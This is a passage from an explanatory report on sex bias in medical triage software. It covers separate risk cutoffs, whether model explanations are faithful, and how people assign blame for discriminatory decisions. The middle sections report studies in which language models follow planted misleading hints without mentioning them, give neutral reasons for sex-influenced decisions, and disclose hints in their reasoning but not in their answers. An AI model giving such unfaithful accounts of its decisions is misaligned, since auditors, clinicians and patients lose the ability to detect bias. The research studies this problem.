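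The drawback is that staff hurry many people who are not seriously ill. Among the chest pain patients at level 2 in Western Australia, about 21 women turned out not to be seriously ill for each woman who was, compared with about 10 men for each seriously ill man. Both figures are well below the limit of 50 needless visits per heart attack used in the earlier example, so for chest pain the benefits of this design outweigh the drawback for both sexes.

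Triage by symptoms alone works less well when the symptoms are vague. A rule that sent everyone with nausea and tiredness to the front of the queue would overwhelm the department, and a narrower rule would miss a 58-year-old whose heart attack causes no chest pain. The program needs more information about these patients, and their sex may help.

### Separate cutoffs for risk

A separate troponin cutoff for each sex corrects a measurement, so that a positive result means the same thing for a woman as for a man. But if a program uses separate risk cutoffs, sending women to hospital at a 2% risk of a heart attack and men at 5%, it treats a man and a woman with the same 3% risk differently, and the developer needs a reason for that.

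One reason to use the patient's sex could be that the program misses a larger share of ill women than of ill men. In the earlier invented example, lowering the cutoff for women to equalise the miss rates led to about 50 needless urgent assessments for each additional heart attack found, which is almost exactly the most that the benefit justifies.

*From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes CoDE-ACS, a program that estimates the probability of a heart attack from troponin, age, sex, other illnesses and the time since symptoms began. It rated 61% of emergency patients as low-probability, compared with 27% under fixed troponin cutoffs, and 99.6% of the patients it rated low did not have a heart attack. Sex is one of several inputs, so it probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The program also needs a blood test, which usually comes after triage.

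Ambulance crews could test troponin before patients reach the hospital. But *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay* reports that a portable test with separate cutoffs for women and men missed about a sixth of affected women and a fifth of affected men (sensitivities of 83.3% and 79.7%). A negative result alone would therefore not justify treating a patient as less urgent.

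### Letting sex raise urgency but never lower it

CODE-MI is an example of a one-way rule because it lowers the cutoff for women and leaves the cutoff for men unchanged. Triage software could apply such a rule by starting from the average risk across both sexes and letting the patient's sex raise that estimate but not lower it.

The table shows four designs applied to the two invented sets of mild symptoms used earlier. Each set has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the cutoff for sending a patient to hospital is 2%.

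| Design | 3% of men and 0.6% of women having a heart attack | 4% of men and 1% of women having a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore sex | 0 needless visits, 36 missed | 1,950 needless visits, 0 missed |
| Use sex | 970 needless visits, 6 missed | 960 needless visits, 10 missed |
| Let sex raise the average risk but not lower it | 970 needless visits, 6 missed | 1,950 needless visits, 0 missed |
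| Give everyone the higher of the two risks | 1,964 needless visits, 0 missed | 1,950 needless visits, 0 missed |

If the risks are accurate and a missed heart attack is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, using the patient's sex does the least harm in both cases. With the second set of symptoms, the one-way rule sends 990 more women to hospital needlessly to find 10 heart attacks, or 99 needless visits for each. But if doctors had missed half of the women's heart attacks, the records would be wrong and the true rate would be 2%. Sending the same women would then find 20 heart attacks, with 49 needless visits for each, which would justify the rule.

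However, the rule does less than its name suggests. With the first set of symptoms, it raises the men above the cutoff and leaves the women below it, so a man and a woman with the same symptoms still get different advice. In a hospital queue, moving men up also makes women wait longer. Giving everyone the higher of the two risks, as in the last design, would give men and women the same advice. But for these symptoms, compared with the one-way rule, it adds about 166 needless visits for each additional heart attack it finds.

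Young and Matthews suggest a related remedy for language models: run every case as both a man and a woman and use the more common answer. When the two answers differ, neither is more common, so the developer has to choose a tie-break, and the cautious choice is the more urgent level. That would raise the level for about 8% of women and 4% of men in DeepSeek, and for more than a fifth of all patients in Nemotron. But DeepSeek also gave different answers in almost 12% of pairs when the text was identical, so many of its patients would move up the queue because of noise rather than a corrected bias. A hospital would have to get consistent answers from the model first, or it would pay for the extra urgent visits with little benefit.

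## What a triage system's explanations can show and hide

A hospital can decide how its triage software should use a patient's sex, but patients and nurses usually see only the urgency level it assigns. Requiring the software to give a reason for each level could help people check whether sex played a part. How well this works depends on the kind of explanation and what readers can do with it.

### Four things called an explanation

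Suppose a triage program scores a 55-year-old woman. It adds 25 points for chest pressure, 10 for nausea and 10 for smoking, and subtracts 8 because she is a woman. Anyone with at least 40 points goes to the emergency department. She has 37, so the program refers her to her family doctor. A man with the same answers has 45 and goes to the emergency department.

Four different things could count as an explanation of her result:

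- The reason the app gives her, such as "these symptoms usually have a less serious cause". A developer can write such sentences in advance, and they need have no connection with the sum.
- The input scores, 25, 10, 10 and −8. They account exactly for the result of a program that adds points. For more complicated models, methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input counted.
- Reasoning text, which a language model writes on the way to its answer. A program that adds points produces none.
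- The cause found by outside testing, such as a swap test. Entering the same woman as a man changes the advice, so her sex made the difference.

Input scores can mislead even when they are exact. An app with room for three reasons would probably list the inputs with the largest scores, which are chest pressure, nausea and smoking. All three reasons are true, but they all raised her triage score. The list would omit the input that kept her out of hospital because it has the smallest score.

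### Faithful or merely plausible

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces the reader. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the applicants' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

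Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. For each fact in a question, they measured how much the model's answers changed when they altered that fact, and how often its explanations implied that the fact mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose a model's explanations always mention chest pain, mention smoking 60% of the time and never mention the patient's sex. If altering these facts changes the chance of an urgent rating by 30, 10 and 0 percentage points respectively, the score is 0.95. If altering the patient's sex instead changes it by 40 points, the score is −0.43, though a reader could not tell the two models apart from their explanations.

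### The argument that explanations expose discrimination

The case for requiring explanations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Explanations state the real causes of a decision.
2. Readers recognise a discriminatory cause when they see one.
3. Someone can then act on it.
4. Therefore, requiring explanations exposes discrimination.

### Do explanations state the real causes?

A patient's sex can change a decision that the software explains in purely clinical terms. If Wong is right about the headache experiment, the patient's sex affected the urgency by changing the diagnosis. A model might tell a 25-year-old woman that she probably has raised pressure in the skull without an identifiable cause, and should see a doctor. If the diagnosis did lower the urgency, that explanation could be faithful to how the model decided, but it would leave out that her sex made the model more likely to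 give that diagnosis. The severity scores would not reveal the problem either, because the models' average scores were between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every version of the patient. Wong analysed the diagnoses but not the models' stated reasons, so it is unclear how often those reasons mentioned the patient's sex.

Studies of hiring and lending have examined the explanations that models produce for their decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models screening job applicants favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. The models' explanations for these decisions sounded neutral.

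Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points in at least one version of the test but rarely cited gender. In two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one and acceptable in the other.

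However, the models often cited such factors. Arcuschin and colleagues counted an influence as hidden only if the model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the relevant answers. For the factors that at least one model hid, most of the other results were cases where a model cited the factor too often for it to count as hidden. A model's explanation is therefore useful evidence when it gives sex as a reason, but shows little when it doesn't.

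Medical experiments on models' explanations have mostly used planted cues instead of the patient's sex. Researchers add a misleading sentence to an exam question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the model mentions the sentence. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint to each of 100 questions that named a wrong answer. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but was just as likely to follow it.

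*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 questions. One was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was right. The study also checked what the models disclosed on 1,153 of those questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer after an invented claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Answer did not mention the claim | Answer did not mention the assertion |
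|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The models followed the bare assertion more often than the invented claim, and mentioned it less often. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, but one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. In triage, a colleague's note of "probably anxiety" might therefore influence a model much more than a woman's own belief that the problem is her heart, and the model might not mention the note.

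A model may also cite reasons that made no difference to its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical facts behind each answer. Removing one of these facts from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and 19.2% when the fact was a symptom.

This test probably exaggerates the problem. A patient with chest pressure, sweating and an abnormal ECG should stay at level 2 even if one of the three is missing, so a faithful explanation could cite all three and still fail the test. Correct answers changed less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), as we would expect if several pieces of evidence supported the correct answers.

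Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited questions given to models, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic" or swapping the patient's sex. In 72.9% of cases, the model's reasoning did not mention the new detail and its answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians judged it still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed. The reasoning was more worrying. For example, one model asked about chronic mountain sickness kept discussing the acute form.

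The reasoning can still show differences that the final answer does not. In *MEDEQUALQA*, changing a patient's pronouns sometimes altered the reasoning but not the diagnosis, so an audit that compared only diagnoses would have missed the change.

The medical experiments are only indirect evidence about triage, because none found triage levels that changed with the patient's sex and then checked whether the model named sex as a reason. A hint that names the answer is also much cruder than an entry for sex, and exam questions have one right answer. Matton and colleagues found that demographic details had little effect on the GPT models' answers to 30 medical exam questions, so there was little influence for the explanations to omit. Still, explanations seem most likely to omit subtle cues. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that models trained to reason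 mentioned obvious cues more often than other models did, but rarely mentioned subtle ones.

### Do readers recognise a discriminatory cause?

Even a faithful explanation helps only if the reader notices the problem it reveals. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice bias that works through a proxy, a fact that stands in for another. In triage, clues left in a blinded record can act as proxies for the patient's sex.

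In one study, 350 people in the United States predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each participant first judged ten applicants, five women and five men, with a computer prediction beside each profile. The program predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had counted towards the prediction.

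The researchers made up the gender and university entries, assigning them so that women repaid late more often. They then trained the program on this data to make it biased.

When the chart showed gender counting against women, participants rated the program less fair than people without a chart did. When it showed a women's college counting against the applicant, their fairness ratings did not change significantly. Some came to regard women's colleges as worse, in line with the program's scoring, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

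In both versions, the chart made decisions less equal. Participants who saw it predicted on-time repayment for fewer women, even in the version where they recognised the bias. Their predictions also became more accurate, probably because women did repay late more often in the artificial data, so someone judging the chart by accuracy alone would have considered it an improvement.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the program approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and told some of them which colleges were linked to women. These warnings lowered the fairness ratings and made decisions more equal among people who had the charts and saw universities. But people who received both charts and warnings were better at noticing the bias than people who received neither, and no better at correcting it. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good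 reason to".

The participants were members of the public judging loans, so the results may not apply to nurses. A nurse might recognise a clinical proxy that a layperson would miss, or might accept it more readily because it sounds medical. Many Americans know that some colleges admit only women, but "atypical pain" does not obviously indicate a patient's sex. Equal approval rates are also a poor standard for triage, because men and women with chest pain are not equally likely to be ill.

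Later research suggests that some people don't look for this kind of bias. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked 26 members of the public which facts mattered for judging whether a loan system was fair. Sixteen thought characteristics such as gender were irrelevant to repaying a loan, and not everyone gave them priority when judging fairness. Someone who reasonably believes gender shouldn't matter in lending may not check whether a system uses it anyway.

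Patients may also find it hard to judge the quality of medical explanations. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 real health questions. The doctors rated some models clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The study had very few raters, and they were not looking for sex bias.

### Can anyone act on it?

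Goyal and colleagues' results are also evidence against the third premise, since participants who noticed the bias against women still approved fewer of them. The reasons participants gave for individual decisions suggest why. Some wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, but they had no easy way to work out what the prediction would have been without it. One agreed that a woman would repay late because "they seem to have more negatives than positives", although her gender was one of the negatives.

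A triage nurse would have less time to do such calculations, and a symptom checker's user may have nobody to complain to. The user also sees only one result. In the Babylon case, a panic attack was a plausible explanation on its own, and only swapping the patient's gender exposed the problem.

Developers can do more than readers can, especially if they have access to a model's internal workings. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in the hiring task without needing the models to state honest reasons. They located the patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and gender, and adjusted them to a neutral midpoint while the models ran. Bias fell below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them.

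Requiring explanations will catch only some discrimination, mainly when a system openly names the patient's sex, and it can make a biased decision more persuasive. A regulator who accepted clinical-sounding reasons as proof of fairness would miss the cases in Wong's experiment. Asking for reasoning can also change the decision. Step-by-step prompts made Young and Matthews' models worse at triage.

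### Who chooses the reasons

The developer usually decides which reasons a user sees. Goyal and colleagues trained their program on 14 facts about each loan, plus gender or university, but showed participants only five of the 14 to avoid overwhelming them. The developer of a triage app has the same good reason to keep explanations short, but a short explanation can also leave out sex, or include it in a line such as "your background risk", without stating anything false.

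The company that runs a language model controls whether outsiders can read the model's reasoning, which is often more informative than its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 0.5%, only the answer acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

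Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether another language model could detect answers that a planted cue had corrupted. When it could read an open model's full reasoning and had guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them, with false alarms on 5% of sound answers. It caught at most 32% from the final answers alone. Companies with the most advanced models generally withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital that buys such a model may only be able to check its final answers.

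Patients with chest pain would gain little from reading pages of a triage system's reasoning text. A hospital could instead require access to this text when it buys a system, store it with the patient's record and let auditors read it. Auditors would also need swap tests, which change only the patient's gender and check whether the triage result changes, because reading the text would miss any influences it leaves out.

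### What would help a patient contest a triage level

A patient can dispute a decision more easily if the explanation shows what would have changed it. If the system tells the 55-year-old woman only that she has chest pressure, nausea and a history of smoking, she has nothing to object to. It would be much more useful to tell her that she scored 37, that the cutoff was 40, and that a man with the same answers would have scored 45 and been sent to hospital.

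A user should also be able to see the facts the program recorded, since Ada recorded chest pain for only one of two matched patients. She could spot and correct an error like that without knowing how the software works.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proposes a more formal version of the comparison with the other sex, which matches the explanation of one person's result with its counterpart for someone of the other sex. In its worked example, a man's favourable result counts as fair because a woman with equivalent facts would also get one. Those facts need not be identical, which suits medicine. In the Edinburgh study, a troponin level of 20 would be above the women's cutoff of 16 but below the men's cutoff of 34, so the counterpart of a woman at 20 would be a man with a higher level. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide what counts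 as equivalent, and a developer who makes that choice alone could hide a bias in it.

Such a comparison is harder to produce with a language model because its answers can vary between identical runs. The hospital would have to run both versions several times and report how often each was rated urgent. Showing users what would raise their level also makes it easier to exaggerate, which would lengthen the queue for everyone else.

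A woman's triage level may be right even if a man would get a different one, because their risks may fall on either side of a well-chosen cutoff. If the explanation includes both risks and the cutoff, a clinician or regulator can check specific things, such as whether her risk was estimated from records that missed women's heart attacks. The patient cannot wait for that investigation, so the most useful thing to put beside her triage level is a quick way to have a nurse review it and, if there is any doubt, record an ECG.

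## How people judge a system that gives a patient's sex as its reason

Triage software seldom tells a woman that her sex lowered her urgency rating. Such a statement would be a discriminatory explanation, meaning one that gives the patient's sex or race as the reason for the decision. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested how people react to such explanations. In three online experiments, 1,153 adults in the United States rated how much blame an AI system, its developer and its user deserved for a decision that went against someone.

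### Taylor's eight-hour wait

In the experiment closest to real triage, 406 people read about Taylor, a woman who has had discomfort in her left arm and nausea for three days. She goes to the emergency room of West Medical, a fictional hospital that uses an AI system to assess patients. The system classifies her as non-critical, and she has to wait.

Lima and colleagues randomly varied the system's reason and Taylor's outcome. The system gave no reason, stated that she had no pre-existing conditions, or stated that she was a woman. After eight hours, either a doctor examined her and prescribed medication for her symptoms, or she had a heart attack and died without proper care. Each participant read one of the six versions.

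Participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the hospital each deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme), and explained their ratings in a sentence or two. They also rated how fair and how harmful the decision was. The researchers did not define blame, because they wanted to capture what people ordinarily mean by it.

The decision was medically doubtful in every version, because Taylor's symptoms suggested a heart attack and a clean medical history does not rule one out. The clinical reason could also disadvantage women indirectly, because younger women who have heart attacks often lack the usual risk factors. Most participants probably did not know this, and most patients would not either.

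### Who got the blame

Participants thought the decision was much less fair when the system gave Taylor's sex as the reason. Their fairness ratings were 1.66 points lower than with no reason (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.10) and 1.85 points lower than with the clinical reason. They also rated the decision as 1.10 points more harmful than with no reason, although what happened to Taylor afterwards was the same. Fairness ratings were only 0.19 points higher with the clinical reason than with no reason, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

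The table shows the average blame. The first three rows combine both endings, and the last two combine all three reasons.

| Version of the story | AI system | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 3.62 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
| No pre-existing conditions | 3.04 | 3.96 | 4.54 |
| Because she is a woman | 3.71 | 4.96 | 5.06 |
| Taylor received medication | 3.15 | 4.16 | 4.40 |
| Taylor died | 3.75 | 4.63 | 5.16 |

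The discriminatory explanation mainly affected blame of the developer, which was 0.70 points higher than with no reason and 1.01 points higher than with the clinical reason. Both differences were statistically significant.

Participants blamed the hospital only 0.32 points more when the system gave the patient's sex as its reason than when it gave no reason, and the confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.74) included zero. The hospital's blame may have had less room to rise, since it was already 4.74 out of 6 when the system gave no reason. It was 0.52 points higher than with the clinical reason, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

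Taylor's death raised the hospital's blame from 4.40 to 5.16, more than any stated reason did. The hospital had used the same software and left her waiting for eight hours in both endings, so participants blamed it partly for an outcome that depended on luck. Most women whom software wrongly ranks as less urgent will not die in the waiting room, so a biased system might attract relatively little blame until one of them does.

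Participants blamed the AI system about as much when it cited Taylor's sex as when it gave no reason (3.71 and 3.62). They blamed it 0.67 points more when it cited her sex than when it cited her medical history, a statistically significant difference. But that difference was not significant in either of the other experiments, so it may be peculiar to this one. A death had a clearer effect, raising blame of the system by 0.60 points.

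### Hiring, race and kidney failure

The other two experiments used the same questions with different stories. In one, 209 people read about a company's AI system rejecting Taylor for a job as a software developer. The system gave no reason, or gave as its reason that she lacked experience or that she was a woman.

In the other, 538 people read a version of the hospital story in which Taylor was either a woman or an African American person. Taylor had either the heart symptoms or signs of kidney failure, such as tiredness and swollen legs. Lima and colleagues added race and kidney disease because doctors have used race in some kidney assessments, so a system might plausibly give race as its reason.

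The table compares blame when the system gave no reason with blame when it gave a discriminatory one.

| Experiment | AI system | Developer | Company or hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 3.25 → 3.18 | 3.51 → 5.25 | 3.91 → 5.07 |
| Taylor's heart symptoms | 3.62 → 3.71 | 4.27 → 4.96 | 4.74 → 5.06 |
| Sex or race, heart or kidney | 3.05 → 3.17 | 3.88 → 4.88 | 4.65 → 4.93 |

A discriminatory explanation increased blame for developers in all three experiments but hardly changed blame for the machine. It increased blame for the company in the hiring story much more than for the hospitals. Blame for the company started lower, so blame for the hospitals may have had little room to rise. Another possibility is that people see rejecting a woman for a job as the company's act but a triage error as a software fault.

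Participants in the third experiment rated the decisions about equally fair whether Taylor's story involved sex or race. Lima and colleagues took this to mean that a lawful discriminatory reason looked as unfair as an illegal one. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because it averages over all participants, about two-thirds of whom had read no discriminatory reason.

When the researchers pooled the three experiments, giving a reason did not in itself change how much people blamed anyone. Discriminatory reasons increased blame most for the developer, less for the company or hospital, and hardly at all for the machine. A patient's death increased blame most for the hospital. The pooled figures are more precise than those from any single experiment, but they have the weaknesses that all three shared, such as recruiting paid online participants.

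In these experiments, participants blamed the humans no more when the system gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. This weakens the argument that explanations help the public hold humans responsible for what machines do. Lima and colleagues also cite an older study in which people blamed a robot's user less when the robot explained its mistake.

The researchers suggest that people assign blame according to who has control. The developer determines what the system considers and what reasons it gives, while the hospital decides whether to use it on patients, and therefore how much harm it can do. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much control participants thought each party had over the reason or the harm. The hospital had also left a woman with possible heart symptoms unexamined for eight hours, and participants could blame it for that regardless of what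 they thought of its software.

### Can a machine deserve blame?

Participants' written comments predicted how much they blamed the machine far better than the story they had read. Lima and colleagues sorted the comments into four groups, and a comment could belong to more than one:

- 417 people held the machine responsible, for example because it had made the judgement.
- 443 pointed to its programming. One wrote that "the system was just acting based on how it was programmed".
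- 194 pointed to how people had used it, often adding that a human should have checked the decision.
- 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine at all.

The researchers left out 160 participants whose comments were incomprehensible or did not blame anyone in particular.

People who held the machine responsible in their comments blamed it 1.77 points more than otherwise similar participants. Those who rejected that idea blamed it 1.36 points less, and those who mentioned programming blamed it 1.02 points less. The comments and the details of the story together explained about 44% of the variation in how much people blamed the machine, compared with about 3% for the story details alone. For blame of developers and users, the comments and story details together explained only about 10% and 8%.

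These figures probably exaggerate how much people's views of machines determine the blame they assign. Participants wrote the comments to justify their ratings, so the two partly record the same opinion. Someone who had just given the machine a 0 would naturally write that software cannot be at fault.

Lima and colleagues found that participants who held the machine responsible blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did, by 0.33 points, and blamed the user about as much. They found no sign that the machine becomes a scapegoat for the people behind it, which is a common worry. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that people do not divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties.

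In the third experiment, the researchers also tried to vary how independent the system seemed by telling some participants that it had learned from past decisions about patients, without explicit rules from its developers. This barely affected how much control people thought the developer had, so the researchers dropped it from their main analysis.

Many triage models learn from data and can pick up a bias that nobody wrote as a rule. After reading a short description of this process, the public may still imagine that a programmer wrote the bias in.

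### What a developer gains by saying nothing

The system treated Taylor the same way whether it gave her sex as the reason or gave no reason, but people blamed the developer more when it gave her sex as the reason (4.96 points) than when it gave none (4.27). The developer of a biased system can therefore expect less blame if the system doesn't disclose the bias.

Participants' judgments were reasonable, because someone who reads that a system gave no reason does not know that it discriminated, and should not blame its developer for something that may not have happened. But these judgments give a company that wants to protect its reputation an incentive to remove the stated reason, which is much easier than removing the bias.

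The company would gain little more by inventing a clinical reason than by staying silent. Compared with silence, a neutral reason changed the developer's blame by +0.27, −0.31 and +0.14 points in the three experiments, and none of these changes was statistically significant. In the Taylor experiment, all three parties received the least blame when the system gave the clinical reason, so a small benefit is possible.

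Lima and colleagues warn that developers could use explanations to hide discrimination. They take some comfort in finding that merely giving an explanation did not shift blame, so they think a developer would probably have to hide discrimination deliberately. That may be too optimistic about language models, which often give neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that a person's sex has influenced. A developer could be blamed less without intending to hide the bias or even knowing about it.

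The experiments also do not show how people's judgments would change if they later learned the hidden reason. Someone might run a swap test on the system that does not disclose its reason, as David Watkins did with Babylon's symptom checker, and show that a man with Taylor's symptoms would have been seen sooner. People might then blame the developer for the concealment as well as the bias. A version of the story could test this by having participants rate the blame, learn the hidden reason and rate the blame again.

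### Are people more forgiving of machines?

When the machine gave a discriminatory reason, participants blamed the developer more, but they did not blame the machine more. Lima and colleagues take the result for the machine as a sign that people may underreact to discrimination by algorithms, but the added blame for the developer shows that participants did react. The experiments also included no human decision-maker, so they can't show whether participants would have been angrier if a nurse had ranked Taylor as non-critical because she was a woman.

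Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, made that comparison in hiring. In most of their eight main studies, participants read about a company that hired few women because either an algorithm or a human recruiter had rated their applications lower. The table shows average ratings from four of the studies, on scales from 0 to 100.

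| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced motive of the decision-maker | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Negative opinion of the company | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and the researchers attribute this to people seeing less prejudice behind its decisions. The first 240 participants showed no clear difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Adding participants after an unclear result can produce false positives, but the researchers registered the extension publicly, and the result also passed a stricter statistical threshold. The same pattern appeared in five further experiments on race, age and sex. The gap was smallest in the largest of these,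 which used about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population.

Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than discrimination by a human, and the gap was largest among those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI. Staff who buy or run a hospital's triage software may therefore be less outraged by its bias than by a colleague's.

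Outrage also depended on who had made the algorithm. Participants who read that it came from a company hostile to women were as outraged as those who read about a biased human. Those who read that it came from a company founded and run by women were much less outraged, although the algorithm had done the same thing. This may explain why the discriminatory explanation in the Taylor story affected judgments of the developer most, since citing a woman's sex as the reason suggests that somebody built the prejudice into the system.

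It is much less clear whether people are also more lenient towards the organisation. Participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm even before they knew of any discrimination. When they learned of it, their outrage rose less than it did for a company with a biased recruiter, but it ended at about the same level, and the difference in the table could be due to chance. In another study, participants judged the company slightly less harshly when it had used an algorithm. The gap in judgments of legal liability was larger, but that question was about intentional discrimination, which people find harder to see in a machine. All the participants in that study were men.

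In an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*) found that participants held public organisations equally responsible whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated. Participants held an organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. A hospital that buys its triage software might therefore face less blame than one that builds it, even if both programs make women wait longer.

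Recent work comparing AI and human decision-makers mostly supports Bigman and colleagues. In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to discrimination by AI and by humans on the basis of education, age and gender. For gender discrimination, the average moral response was 4.49 when AI was responsible and 5.28 when a human was. The gap was wider on the behavioural part of the measure (3.75 against 4.86). The researchers attribute the weaker response to people seeing AI as less able to feel and to form intentions.

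*The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that paper, cites a medical example in which customers were less dissatisfied with a robot pharmacist's prescription error than with a human pharmacist's. It also reports that people respond more strongly to an AI's wrongdoing when the AI seems more human and they expect more of it. Making an AI seem human may not be enough by itself to strengthen the response. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, describing the algorithm as humanlike led people to see more prejudice in it but did not change their outrage.

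*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports the opposite result. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. The conflicting results suggest that people's judgments depend on details of the story or on how the researchers ask the question.

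Discrimination by a machine could do further damage by making stereotypes look like facts. Lima and colleagues cite an earlier draft of Bigman and colleagues' paper as evidence that people endorse stereotypes more after an algorithm discriminates. The final version offers little support for this. Participants were no more likely to agree that men are statistically better at mathematics after an algorithm had discriminated against women (19.8) than after a human had (19.7). The result might differ for a medical stereotype such as "women rarely have heart attacks", which sounds more like a clinical fact.

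### Software that favours women

Some remedies for biased triage also use a patient's sex, but to raise women's urgency ratings. A hospital that adopts one might have to defend it to the public. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people about software that helps decide whom to interview for a job or release on bail (*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*). Depending on the version, the software treated everyone equally, favoured historically privileged groups, or favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination. The researchers call the last kind affirmative. A control group read nothing about whom the software favoured.

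People of all political views, races and genders approved of equal treatment and condemned software that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about software that favoured marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as software that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, racial minorities approved of it and the racial majority did not. Telling participants that past decisions had been unjust did not change their opinions. Participants also disagreed about which groups, if any, society had marginalised, and the researchers think this partly explains the division.

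The results suggest that hospitals can expect wide agreement that software should not make women wait longer because they are women, but much less agreement about whether it should move women up the queue. Triage is more like hiring than bail in this respect, because moving one patient up the queue can move another down.

However, the software in those stories favoured people who were otherwise similar to the rest, whereas a lower troponin cutoff for women corrects a measurement. Some people might accept that cutoff as accurate medicine and still reject software that sends women to hospital at a lower risk than men. Lima and colleagues mention research on a case somewhere between the two, cancer software that uses demographic information to make up for past underdiagnosis. They did not test how people judge such medical examples.

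### From observers to patients

Nobody appears to have repeated the Taylor experiment with patients or emergency staff. Its participants were 34 years old on average, had read a few sentences about a stranger, and had nothing at stake. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge a decision differently when it harms them.

Victims may well judge discrimination by an algorithm differently from other people. In Bigman and colleagues' British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did. Among women, the difference was smaller and just short of statistical significance. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they describe their studies as being about people the discrimination did not affect.

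Patients may also expect more of a machine than observers do. In *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, an interview study about stroke care, some participants hoped AI would make care fairer by compensating for staff's assumptions about people. Bigman, Yam and colleagues, in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, found that people who feel threatened by inequality are more willing to let algorithms decide, although people generally dislike algorithms making important medical decisions. A woman who trusted the software to ignore her sex might be angrier than an observer on learning that it had not. This is only a guess, but it would fit Hu and colleagues' finding about raised expectations.

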